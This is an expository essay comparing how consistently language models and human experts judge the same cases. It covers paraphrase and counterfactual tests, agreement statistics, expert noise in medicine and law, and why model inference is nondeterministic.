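# Consistency of Reasoning in Language Models Compared with Human Experts

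## What would it mean for a language model to hold a stable model of a domain?

Language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. People now bring these programs questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or an engineer, and most tests of the answers measure only whether they are correct. Clients also expect experts to be consistent. An expert should judge a case the same way a month later, when it is described in different words, and when questioned about it, and should follow the principles they profess. Researchers now hold language models to the same standard, partly because advice that changes with the wording of a question is of limited use, and partly because steady answers may indicate that the model relies on a single working picture of the subject.

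A man comes off a long flight with one swollen, aching calf and messages a physician to ask whether he can wait it out at home. She tells him to see someone today. A month later she gets the same facts in a chattier message full of apologies, and she gives the same answer. When the patient asks why, she explains that long immobility can cause a clot, which can travel to the lungs. A listener can predict from that reason that she would answer differently if both calves ached the day after a marathon. A chatbot given the two messages in separate conversations may say "today" both times, for the same reason. It may say "today" to one and "rest and see" to the other. Or it may say "today" to both and to the marathon runner as well, because it gives that answer to everyone with sore legs.

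Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, ran a similar test with ten physicians and five older models. They had cases rewritten in a more colourful or more anxious tone, or with the patient's gender swapped or removed, and scored every decision against the majority view of three physicians on the original text. GPT-4o agreed with that majority 91.7% of the time on the original wording, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but its agreement fell by about ten points on the more colourful versions. No physician saw two versions of a case, so the study does not show whether any one doctor would have changed her mind. Repeat readings of the same cases show that doctors do change their minds, so the steady physician described above is an ideal.

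### The terms, and a test with two sides

A *domain model* is whatever inside a person or system represents how a subject works and produces answers about it. The physician's domain model includes some understanding of clots, immobility and lungs. A domain model can be a compact causal picture or a collection of unconnected rules.

*Consistency* means giving the same judgment when nothing relevant has changed. *Coherence* means that different judgments fit together logically or probabilistically. A doctor who puts the chance of a clot at 30% and the chance of "a clot or a torn muscle" at 20% is incoherent, even if she gives the same two numbers every time. *Sensitivity* means changing the judgment when something relevant has changed. Papers on language models also use the word for unwanted reactions to wording, which is nearly the opposite. *Validity* means being right, or measuring what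 one means to measure. A doctor who sends home every patient with a swollen calf is consistent, but her judgment isn't valid, because some of them will have clots.

If a language model's answers come from a stable model of a domain, they should stay the same when only the wording of a question changes, and change when the facts do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a testing method called CheckList, took this pairing from software engineering. An invariance test alters the input in a way that should not affect the answer, while a directional expectation test alters it in a way that should shift the answer in a known way. Neither test needs an answer key, because the tester compares the model's outputs with one another, which helps in fields where experts dispute the right answer.

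A test of invariance alone, or of responsiveness to facts alone, is easy to pass. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model producing generic, template-like text would score as perfectly invariant. A system that answered at random would look responsive to facts only because its answers would vary regardless of the facts.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

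At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. How it picks depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, at lower temperatures it favours the more likely tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. A chatbot running at temperature 1 can therefore give different answers to the same question, so any test of how rewording affects answers needs a baseline for how much they vary when the question is repeated unchanged.

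The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. All of this text, relevant or not, can influence every prediction. A new conversation starts with a fresh window, and unless the product adds a memory feature, only the weights, the numbers set during training, carry over. This gives experimenters an advantage over those who study people, because a physician who is retested may recognise a case and repeat her earlier answer to stay consistent.

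Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends on this reasoning because it becomes part of the context window. This could improve consistency by letting the model pick out the relevant facts in a question, or reduce it by adding hundreds of sampled tokens that may stray from the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without written reasoning in six sizes of the open model Qwen 3. Written reasoning raised both accuracy and consistency, but much inconsistency remained.

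### Both sides of the test in practice

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas in which two recommendations are both defensible, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. They ran each dilemma ten times on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature 1.0 and took the majority answer. They then measured the *flip rate*, which here is the share of single trials that departed from that answer. The flip rate was 3% on unchanged text and stayed below 9% however heavily the researchers reworded the value-laden phrases. It rose to 23% when they reversed the values, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other.

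A stable model would produce this order. Nobody can say how good 23% is, because the dilemmas have no answer key and a patient's reversed wish may not outweigh everything else in the case.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses published prescribing rules as an answer key. It contains pairs of questions in which one patient fact, such as age or kidney function, decides whether a rule applies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 28 models, got 87.7% of ordinary fixed questions right but only 48.3% of the pairs, where both answers had to be correct. The average for pairs was 20.0%. Often a model's rationale included the new fact, but its answer kept the old warning. A model that hasn't learned the rule also fails the pair, so the score mixes ignorance with rigidity. Comparing questions where the fact brought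 a warning into force with those where it should have lifted one shows some of the rigidity separately. GPT-5.2 was right on 63.4% of the first kind and 42.6% of the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such gap (74.6% and 77.9%).

A *paraphrase* must keep the meaning and the correct answer, and software that rates sentences by similarity doesn't reliably test for that. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out that a sentence saying a patient "has" chest pain and one saying the patient "denies" it may score as nearly identical. They kept a rewording only if it and the original logically implied each other, and then had another model and a clinical expert check the result. Without a check like this, a tester will record sensible changes of answer as inconsistency.

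### Equal scores, unequal steadiness

Accuracy alone can miss all of this. Suppose two models answer 100 questions under two wordings, and each scores 80 both times.

| | Right under both | Right only under wording 1 | Right only under wording 2 | Right under neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Model B | 65 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Model A answers the same 80 of the 100 questions correctly under both wordings. Model B's correctness changes on 30 questions. Under wording 2, it misses 15 of the 80 questions it got right under wording 1, or about 19%, but it gets 15 others right, so its score stays the same. If a question counts as known only when the model answers it correctly under both wordings, Model A's total is 80 and Model B's is 65. If a correct answer under either wording is enough, the totals are 80 and 95. More than 30 of Model B's answers may have changed, because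 a model can replace one wrong answer with another without changing its score.

Real models behave like this. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, none newer than GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, with sampling randomness turned off. For each question, they compared the grade on the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the small Qwen 3 1.7B had the same accuracy by both measures, but its grade changed on 23% of questions. Declining to answer was a separate grade, so some of these changes were between answering incorrectly and declining to answer. GPT-4.1's grade changed on 9% of questions, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

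Stronger models show a milder form of this problem. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before otherwise unchanged questions. With written reasoning off, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by less than one point on each of four benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's changed by at most 2.1 points. But accuracy rose on some individual questions and fell on others. On the worst-affected tenth of questions in MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, accuracy fell by 26 points for GPT-5.4 and 10 for GPT-5.5, after the researchers subtracted an estimate of the drop that repeated sampling alone would produce.

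### Agreement beyond chance, and entropy

Model B's results under the two wordings agree on 70 questions of 100, which sounds respectable. But two unconnected sets of answers, each 80% right, would agree quite often by luck: both right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), 68% in all. *Kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was available:

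κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Model B that gives (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Model A scores 1. A weighted coin that came up "right" 80% of the time, whatever the question, would on average fill Model B's row with 64, 16, 16 and 4. So Model B's results show how often it is right, but they are almost no help in predicting which questions it will get right next time.

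A version called Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among many judges. Chandak and colleagues report a value of 0.244 for 25 physicians on their dilemmas, which is low by design. This value reflects between-person variation, or how much judges differ from each other, but not within-person variation, or how much one judge's answers change over time, because each physician answered each case once.

Krippendorff's *alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing ratings and can treat a near miss as less serious than a contradiction. When physicians in the same study labelled whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect a given value, pairs of them agreed 59% of the time and alpha was 0.527. Most of the disagreements were near misses, in which one physician chose "neutral" and the other did not.

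*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of answers is. For ten answers to a question with two options, it is 0 bits when all ten match, about 0.47 when they split nine to one, and 1 when they split evenly. In January 2026 Chandak and colleagues put their dilemmas to twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and for eleven of them the entropy on the median case was zero. The median for the physician panel was 0.855, the entropy of an 18-to-7 vote. The model figures measure variation in one model's repeated answers, while the physician figure measures disagreement among 25 people. The gap therefore doesn't show that models are steadier than doctors, since it would be much the same if every physician were perfectly consistent.

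### What might lie behind steady answers

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Researchers disagree about whether language models contain anything similar, and part of the disagreement is about what would count as such a model.

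The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a demanding definition of world models in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. She describes them as compressed, simulatable models that capture causal structure and yield predictions. She also uses a ranking of models from Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as the example. A look-up table contains answers only to a fixed set of questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, an orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator can compute what would happen if the Sun were heavier. The physician with the calf case needs a model close to the simulator, since she has to say what would follow if the facts were different.

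*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) looks for a world model in a network's internal activity, because behaviour alone cannot show that one exists. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a stored table without having a model of the game in any useful sense. Under the paper's definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from its internal activity. The function must be simple because a complex one might work out the state itself. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could recover the same state directly from the input.

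The best-known evidence comes from a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell's sequel, reports that simple classifiers could read the contents of the board from the network's activity with 99.5% accuracy, and that when researchers edited that activity, the predicted moves changed to match. Researchers later traced the board representation to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that each cover a few squares and sometimes contradict each other. In February 2025 Mitchell concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing, and added that humans probably use a mix of models and heuristics too. Her positive evidence came from small networks trained on games and mazes, which are very different from a frontier model (one of the most capable at its date) answering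 medical questions.

A bag of heuristics can give very consistent answers in familiar cases but fail when the facts change. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. With a street map, it could have found detours. Testing whether a model's answers change correctly when the facts change is therefore more informative in this dispute than testing whether they stay the same when only the wording changes, especially on cases the model is unlikely to have seen.

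Interpretationists, who follow the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational (*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, 2024). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) contrasts this view with representationalism, which ties belief to inner states that represent the world. Inconsistency weakens the interpretationist case for belief. If no single belief about the calf predicts the chatbot's answers to both messages, there is little reason to attribute one. Some researchers now test this by inferring a hidden degree of belief from many answers and checking whether it predicts others. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) urges caution about the vocabulary of belief, since people also say a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have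 changed without meaning it literally.

David Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief", which sets aside whether the beliefs are real. He also argues, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that a user talks to something bound to the memory thread of one conversation. If so, the man with the swollen calf who asks in two conversations has consulted two advisers with identical training, and neither has contradicted itself if their advice differs. But both advisers run on the same weights, so a stable domain model, if there is one, would have to be in those weights.

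## How consistent are human experts?

Some of the best-known evidence that experts have a stable domain model comes from a card-sorting experiment. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, typed 24 mechanics problems from a textbook onto cards. They gave the cards to eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics, and asked them to group the problems by how similarly they would be solved, without pencil and paper. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects and terms on the card, putting blocks on ramps together and a merry-go-round with a rotating disc. The PhD students grouped problems by the law that would solve them, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the problems looked nothing alike.

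To test this interpretation, the researchers wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of the problems described the same situation but ended with different questions, which required different laws. A beginner filed two problems under conservation of energy because their wording was about energy, although both depended on momentum. A physics professor who had already thought through the problems disagreed with the researchers' analysis of only one of the 20. Someone who sorts like the professor is both consistent and sensitive, because they keep the category when only the cover story changes but switch when a new question requires a different law.

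When everyone sorted the original 24 cards again, the undergraduates reproduced their piles about as closely as the PhD students did. The second sort followed soon after the first and took about five minutes, so memory probably explains some of this consistency. Even so, a beginner can sort physics problems consistently by criteria that have little to do with physics. The beginners also noticed the important words. In a separate exercise, eight graduate students and eight beginners circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, and the beginners circled nearly all the words that the graduate students did. The experts inferred more from those words. Two experienced teachers of mechanics explained their choice of method by pointing to features such as "no external forces", which they often had to work out because the text didn't state them.

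These were small groups, and the "experts" in the first sort were still students. Mason and Singh later gave sorting tasks with some of the same problems to three whole classes and reported findings that contrast with the original ones (*Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*), so the clean split may not hold for beginners in general.

### Scoring a judge without an answer key

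Experts can't look up the correct prison sentence or essay grade the way a physicist can look up which law applies. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed that experts in such fields should at least give similar judgments to similar cases and different judgments to different ones (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *How generalizable is good judgment?*).

David Weiss and James Shanteau turned this into a number in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They called it the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, adding the name of the statistician William Cochran, who had earlier proposed a similar ratio for comparing measuring instruments. The index divides how well a judge tells cases apart by how much the judge varies on the same case:

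CWS = (mean square between cases) / (mean square between repeat judgments of the same case)

Suppose three doctors each see three patients twice, and each time rate the danger from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Between cases | Between repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and discerning | 15, 25 | 45, 55 | 75, 85 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
| Nearly always says 50 | 50, 52 | 48, 50 | 50, 50 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
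| Discerning but erratic | 0, 40 | 30, 70 | 60, 100 | 1,800 | 800 | 2.25 |

The steady doctor's averages for the three patients are 20, 50 and 80, and her overall average is 50. The squared distances from 50 are 900, 0 and 900. Multiplying their sum by two, for the two ratings per patient, and dividing by two (the number of patients minus one) gives 1,800. Each of her six ratings is 5 points from her average for that patient, so the squared differences add up to 150. Dividing by three (six ratings minus three patients) gives 50, and 1,800 / 50 is 36.

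The doctor who nearly always says 50 is the most repeatable of the three, and his ratings of the same patient never differ by more than two points. He still scores 1.5, below even the erratic doctor, because his ratings barely distinguish one patient from another. If he had said exactly 50 every time, the index would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

A high score doesn't prove that a judge is right. If the steady doctor swapped her ratings for patients A and C, rating the safest patient as the most endangered, she would still score 36. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) therefore call a high index necessary but not sufficient for expertise in *Criteria for performance evaluation*. They tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did timed mental arithmetic, and twelve experienced golfers putted from nine positions. Rankings by the index correlated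 moderately with rankings by accuracy, at .46 for arithmetic and .68 for golf.

Forecasting gives similar evidence. Mellers and colleagues studied "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of entrants in tournaments to predict world events. They matched or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of consistency, discrimination and coherence. So in people these qualities tend to accompany accuracy, but the link is too loose to use any of them as a measure of it.

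### The same case, months later

Radiologists are a good test of consistency because an image doesn't change between readings. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed data from 102 radiologists who read two sets of mammograms three to nine months apart, without knowing that some images appeared in both. For each mammogram, they decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The median radiologist reversed that decision on 21% of the repeated cases, and the middle half of the group ranged from 14% to 28%.

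The paper's other dataset comes from 13 people who read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart, looking for serious abnormalities. Five were medical radiologists, and the rest were chiropractors or chiropractic radiologists. They changed 13% of their diagnoses.

Neither figure is a general error rate for the profession. All 58 repeated mammograms came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years, so every reversal was between a correct all-clear and a false alarm, and the data can't show how often radiologists would change their minds about a tumour. In the spine data, median accuracy rose from 86% to 91% between sessions, so some of the changes were improvements. The mammogram readers' median accuracy was 72% the first time and 68% the second.

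Doctors also sometimes give different judgments when they read the same written case twice. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for a repeated case were within 10 percentage points 62% of the time, but differed by more than 20 points in 13% of comparisons.

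Surgeons deciding on operations seem to be at least as inconsistent as the radiologists. A review by Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, includes a survey in which surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases and later judged the same cases again. Only two cases had fewer than 10% of their responses reversed. Eight had between 20% and 29% reversed, and one had more than 40% reversed.

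### Why the changes gather on disputed cases

Litvinova and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of judgment. An expert judging a case samples several cues, such as the edge or density of a shadow, and goes with the majority. When the expert sees the case again months later, they sample again and may draw a different mix. If an expert samples three cues, the majority will be right 97% of the time when each cue has a 90% chance of pointing to the right answer, but only about 65% of the time when each has a 60% chance.

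Let P be the probability that the expert gets a particular case right on any one reading, and assume that the two readings are independent. The expert can be inconsistent in two ways. Being right and then wrong has probability P × (1 − P), and being wrong and then right has probability (1 − P) × P. Adding them gives the probability of two conflicting judgments, I:

I = 2P(1 − P)

| P | Calculation | I |
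|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 50% |

An expert who is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case will therefore contradict herself on 18% of repeat readings. The formula gives the same rate when P is 0.1, so experts are just as consistent on a case that nearly all of them get wrong.

P describes one expert, and researchers can't observe it from a single reading. But if experts are roughly interchangeable, the share of a panel that gets a case right estimates P. When nine out of ten colleagues agree, the cues mostly point one way, and each expert will probably give the same answer next time. When the panel splits evenly, the cues conflict, and each expert is close to equally likely to give either answer. Both datasets fit this prediction, most clearly the mammograms. The more the readers disagreed about an image, the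 more often individual readers changed their minds about it, and the less confident they had been at the start, although none of them knew what the others had said. Before the researchers accounted for this disagreement, inconsistency also varied far more between images than between readers.

The formula applies to one case at a time and gives wrong answers when P is an average across cases. For the mammogram readers' 72% accuracy, it gives an expected rate of change of 40%, about twice the observed 21%. This gap would be expected if some images are harder than others. For example, if every reader is always right on one image and right half the time on another, average accuracy is 75% and the average rate of change is 25%, but the formula with P = 0.75 gives 37.5%.

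Lasting differences between experts also lower the reversal rate. Imagine a panel in which half the members have a 90% chance of recommending surgery for a given patient and half have a 10% chance. The panel splits evenly, as it would if everyone tossed a coin, but each member reverses only 18% of the time. The surgeons in the review by Dlugos and colleagues somewhat resemble this panel. Fewer than 70% of them agreed on eight of the 19 cases. With two possible answers, the formula predicts a reversal rate above 40% on each of those eight, but the rate exceeded 40% on only one case. Some surgeons may have remembered their earlier answers, but many probably also had settled views that differed from those of their colleagues.

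### Different experts, different answers

The most quoted figures on expert unreliability measure disagreement between experts. They come from a study at an insurance company, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made famous in their book *Noise* (2021). Kahneman describes the study in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). About 50 underwriters who specialized in insuring financial firms against fraud read realistic cases and set a premium for each. The researchers then took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $80,000 and $140,000 differ by $60,000 and average $110,000, which gives about 55%.

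When two underwriters priced the same case, the median difference between their premiums was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters deciding what to pay out on identical claims, it was 43%. In a survey reported in *Noise*, 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and their median answer was 10%.

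The 55% measures variation between underwriters, so it does not show that any one of them would set a different premium next month. Kahneman and his co-authors divide the disagreement within an organisation into three parts. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise). Some are harsher only on certain kinds of case (stable pattern noise). For example, a doctor may always send farmers with chest pain for an angiogram because he once missed a farmer's heart disease. Any judge may also be tired or rushed on the day (occasion noise). Only occasion noise makes a person judge the same case differently at different times. An audit in which each person sees each case once measures all three together, so some unknown part of the 55% would remain even if every underwriter followed the same policy.

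Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same separation in a model where each judge has a fixed bias and each judgment adds a new random error. One of its test cases is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. About half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). This too is variation between people, since nobody judged the same paper twice.

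In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read pairs of well-known moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected those of other academics and the general public, even though much of philosophers' training consists of applying principles evenly across cases. In one pair, a bystander can save several people from a runaway trolley, in one scenario by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person and in the other by pushing someone into its path. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

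Different philosophers saw the scenarios in different orders, so the experiments show only a shift across the group. The finding about principles counts more against the idea that experts reason from rules to cases. If reading the push scenario first changes whether philosophers accept a rule about using someone as a means, at least some of them are fitting the rule to the verdicts they have just given.

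### Do experts follow the principles they state?

A doctor may say that she judges back pain mainly by how well the patient can move. A researcher can test this by asking her to rate a few dozen invented patients who differ in mobility, pain, sleep and motivation. A regression then estimates how much each factor affected her ratings. This method is called policy capturing, and the estimated weights are a revealed principle that can be compared with her stated principle. A closely related method, judgement analysis, goes back to the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik and took shape in the 1950s, according to *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement*.

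*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* applied the method to 28 general practitioners in Ireland, who rated patients with chronic low back pain on the current severity of the case and the risk of future disability. Mobility and current pain counted for more in the severity ratings, and the patient's motivation counted for more in the predictions, so the doctors sensibly adapted their weighting to the question. A weighted sum accounted for 78% of the variation in their severity ratings and 71% in their predictions. The remaining variation could come from inconsistency, or from a rule that a weighted sum can't express, such as treating pain as alarming only when mobility is also poor. Distinguishing between these explanations requires doctors to rate the same cases more than once.

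Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021), in *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*, reviewed studies that infer how people weigh information from their judgments of a series of cases. Only 164 of the 955 studies reported how well people's judgments repeated. In those that did, the average reliability was .78, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable judgments. These studies often test students, so the figure doesn't describe experts alone, but it suggests that most of how a person judges cases stays the same on a repeat and a noticeable part changes.

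This kind of inconsistency can make experts' judgments less accurate. Arbuzov notes that a formula fitted to an expert's past decisions can outperform the expert. The formula uses the expert's weights but applies them the same way each time.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early evidence on whether people know how much weight they give each factor in a judgment. In *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971), they concluded that people tend to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate how heavily they rely on a few major ones. An expert who lists eight considerations may be deciding mostly on two or three.

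This isn't necessarily simple self-deception. The regression describes the decisions but not necessarily the thinking behind them, as *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* notes in planning a study of physicians. If two factors rise and fall together in the cases, the regression can't cleanly divide the weight between them. People may also know more than they can put into numbers. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found around 1990 that many students who had described their weights poorly could still pick out their own inferred policy from a set that included other people's. The studies support the view that experts' stated weights are a rough and somewhat flattering guide to their decisions, but not that their stated principles have nothing to do with those decisions.

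Physicians also bring values to decisions that look purely clinical. Hermann, Trachsel and Biller-Andorno (2015), in *Physicians' Personal Values in Determining Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, surveyed doctors about their values and about how they decide whether a patient is competent to accept or refuse treatment. Doctors who scored higher on values such as achievement and conformity were more likely to set a stricter standard when more was at stake. A survey can't establish what those doctors do with patients, or whether they would name these values as reasons. But differences in values may be one reason why colleagues who have read the same guidelines continue to differ.

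### The baseline for a machine

Whether a language model that sometimes changes its answer is less consistent than an expert depends on which cases it changes its answer on. If 95% of specialists agree on a case, the formula gives an ordinary specialist at most a 9.5% chance of self-contradiction, so a model that reverses itself on a quarter of such cases is less consistent than the specialists. But a model with the same reversal rate may be more consistent than many specialists on cases that split the profession evenly.

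Consistency on the evenly split cases is also the easiest kind to misread. If a model gives the same answer every time, that may reflect a settled judgment about the case, as with some of the surgeons, or the model may give that answer whatever the case, the equivalent of answering 50 for every patient. Only its answers to other cases would distinguish the two.

The time between repeated judgments also matters. The radiologists' 21% reflects judgments made months apart, with other work in between, whereas a tester can ask a model the same question ten times in an afternoon, in separate conversations, with the weights unchanged. A low flip rate is easier to achieve under those conditions, so comparing it directly with the radiologists' figure would make the model look better than it should. A fair comparison would give both the same cases and count the same kind of decision.

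## Does a model give the same answer when asked again or in other words?

A commercial language model service can give two different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely next token and so should repeat itself exactly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

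A model computes its probabilities from very long sums. Servers save time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so the same request can produce different probabilities at different times. The differences are tiny and can change the output only where two tokens are almost equally likely. But once the model has picked a different token, it uses that changed text to predict every later token. When Thinking Machines Lab sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different completions, which first diverged at around the 103rd token.

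Servers also store calculations from earlier requests and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this can change an answer even when requests arrive one at a time, and cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes the sampling repeatable but not the arithmetic. Engineers can make the arithmetic repeatable by having the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but the software then runs more slowly. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's output fell by 56% when a single request in the batch required repeatable arithmetic.

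A changed answer at temperature 0 therefore shows that two continuations were nearly tied somewhere in the text, though not necessarily at the final answer. The tie may have been between two ways of starting a sentence, which then led to different reasoning.

### Hard cases, asked again and again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models change their verdict, and not only their wording, when asked the same question again. They took 500 US federal appeals in which three judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make the case harder for the tested models to recognise. The researchers then asked three models which side should win, 20 times per question at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both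 answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

These percentages count a question as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed from the rest, which is more likely than a conflict between two answers. Suppose a model favours one side 95% of the time. By the formula for repeat readings, two answers will conflict 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), but a set of 20 will include at least one dissenting answer 64% of the time. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers, so a lawyer who asked twice would see reversals at a much lower rate than these percentages.

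A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models' conclusions on that question varied between runs. Human judges also differ over standards this loose.

Radiologists tended to change their minds about the same difficult images, whereas these models were mostly unstable on different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated, and the correlations between models ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. The choice of cases probably weakened the correlations, since every case had already divided a panel of judges and there were no easy cases on which all the models could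 be stable. Stability was a poor guide to accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, but the two agreed with the real court about equally often (52.9% and 53.9%).

Landon, Savage and colleagues gave six systems four short hospital cases in March and April 2025 (*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, 2025). They used default settings and five new sessions for each case. In one case, a man with heart failure had a haemoglobin level of 6.9, just below the usual threshold of 7 for a blood transfusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended waiting in three sessions and transfusing in two.

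The six systems and four cases make 24 combinations. In 12 of them the system gave the same recommendation all five times, in six the answers split four to one, and in six they split three to two, the most inconsistent result possible with five answers and two options. Five coin tosses would split three to two about 63% of the time and all match only 6% of the time, so the systems were far from guessing. But in the six combinations with a three-to-two split, five sessions were too few to show which recommendation the system favoured.

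OpenEvidence, a system trained on medical literature, gave the same answer every time in all four cases. But it was the only system that didn't mention the risk of stroke when advising whether a patient should restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered every time that a man recovering from pneumonia should stay in hospital, and each time it misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. Measuring consistency alone would miss both problems.

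### How much of the error is random?

Asking the same question many times also makes it possible to separate two ways of being wrong. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg. One model answers 110 every time. Another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Each is always off by 10, so each has an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all *bias*, the gap between its average answer and the truth. The second model's error is all *variance*, the scatter of its answers around their own average. In general:

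error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They call this share "error-incoherence", though it concerns consistency rather than coherence because it compares answers to the same question. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated a version of this share from the probabilities the model gave each option.

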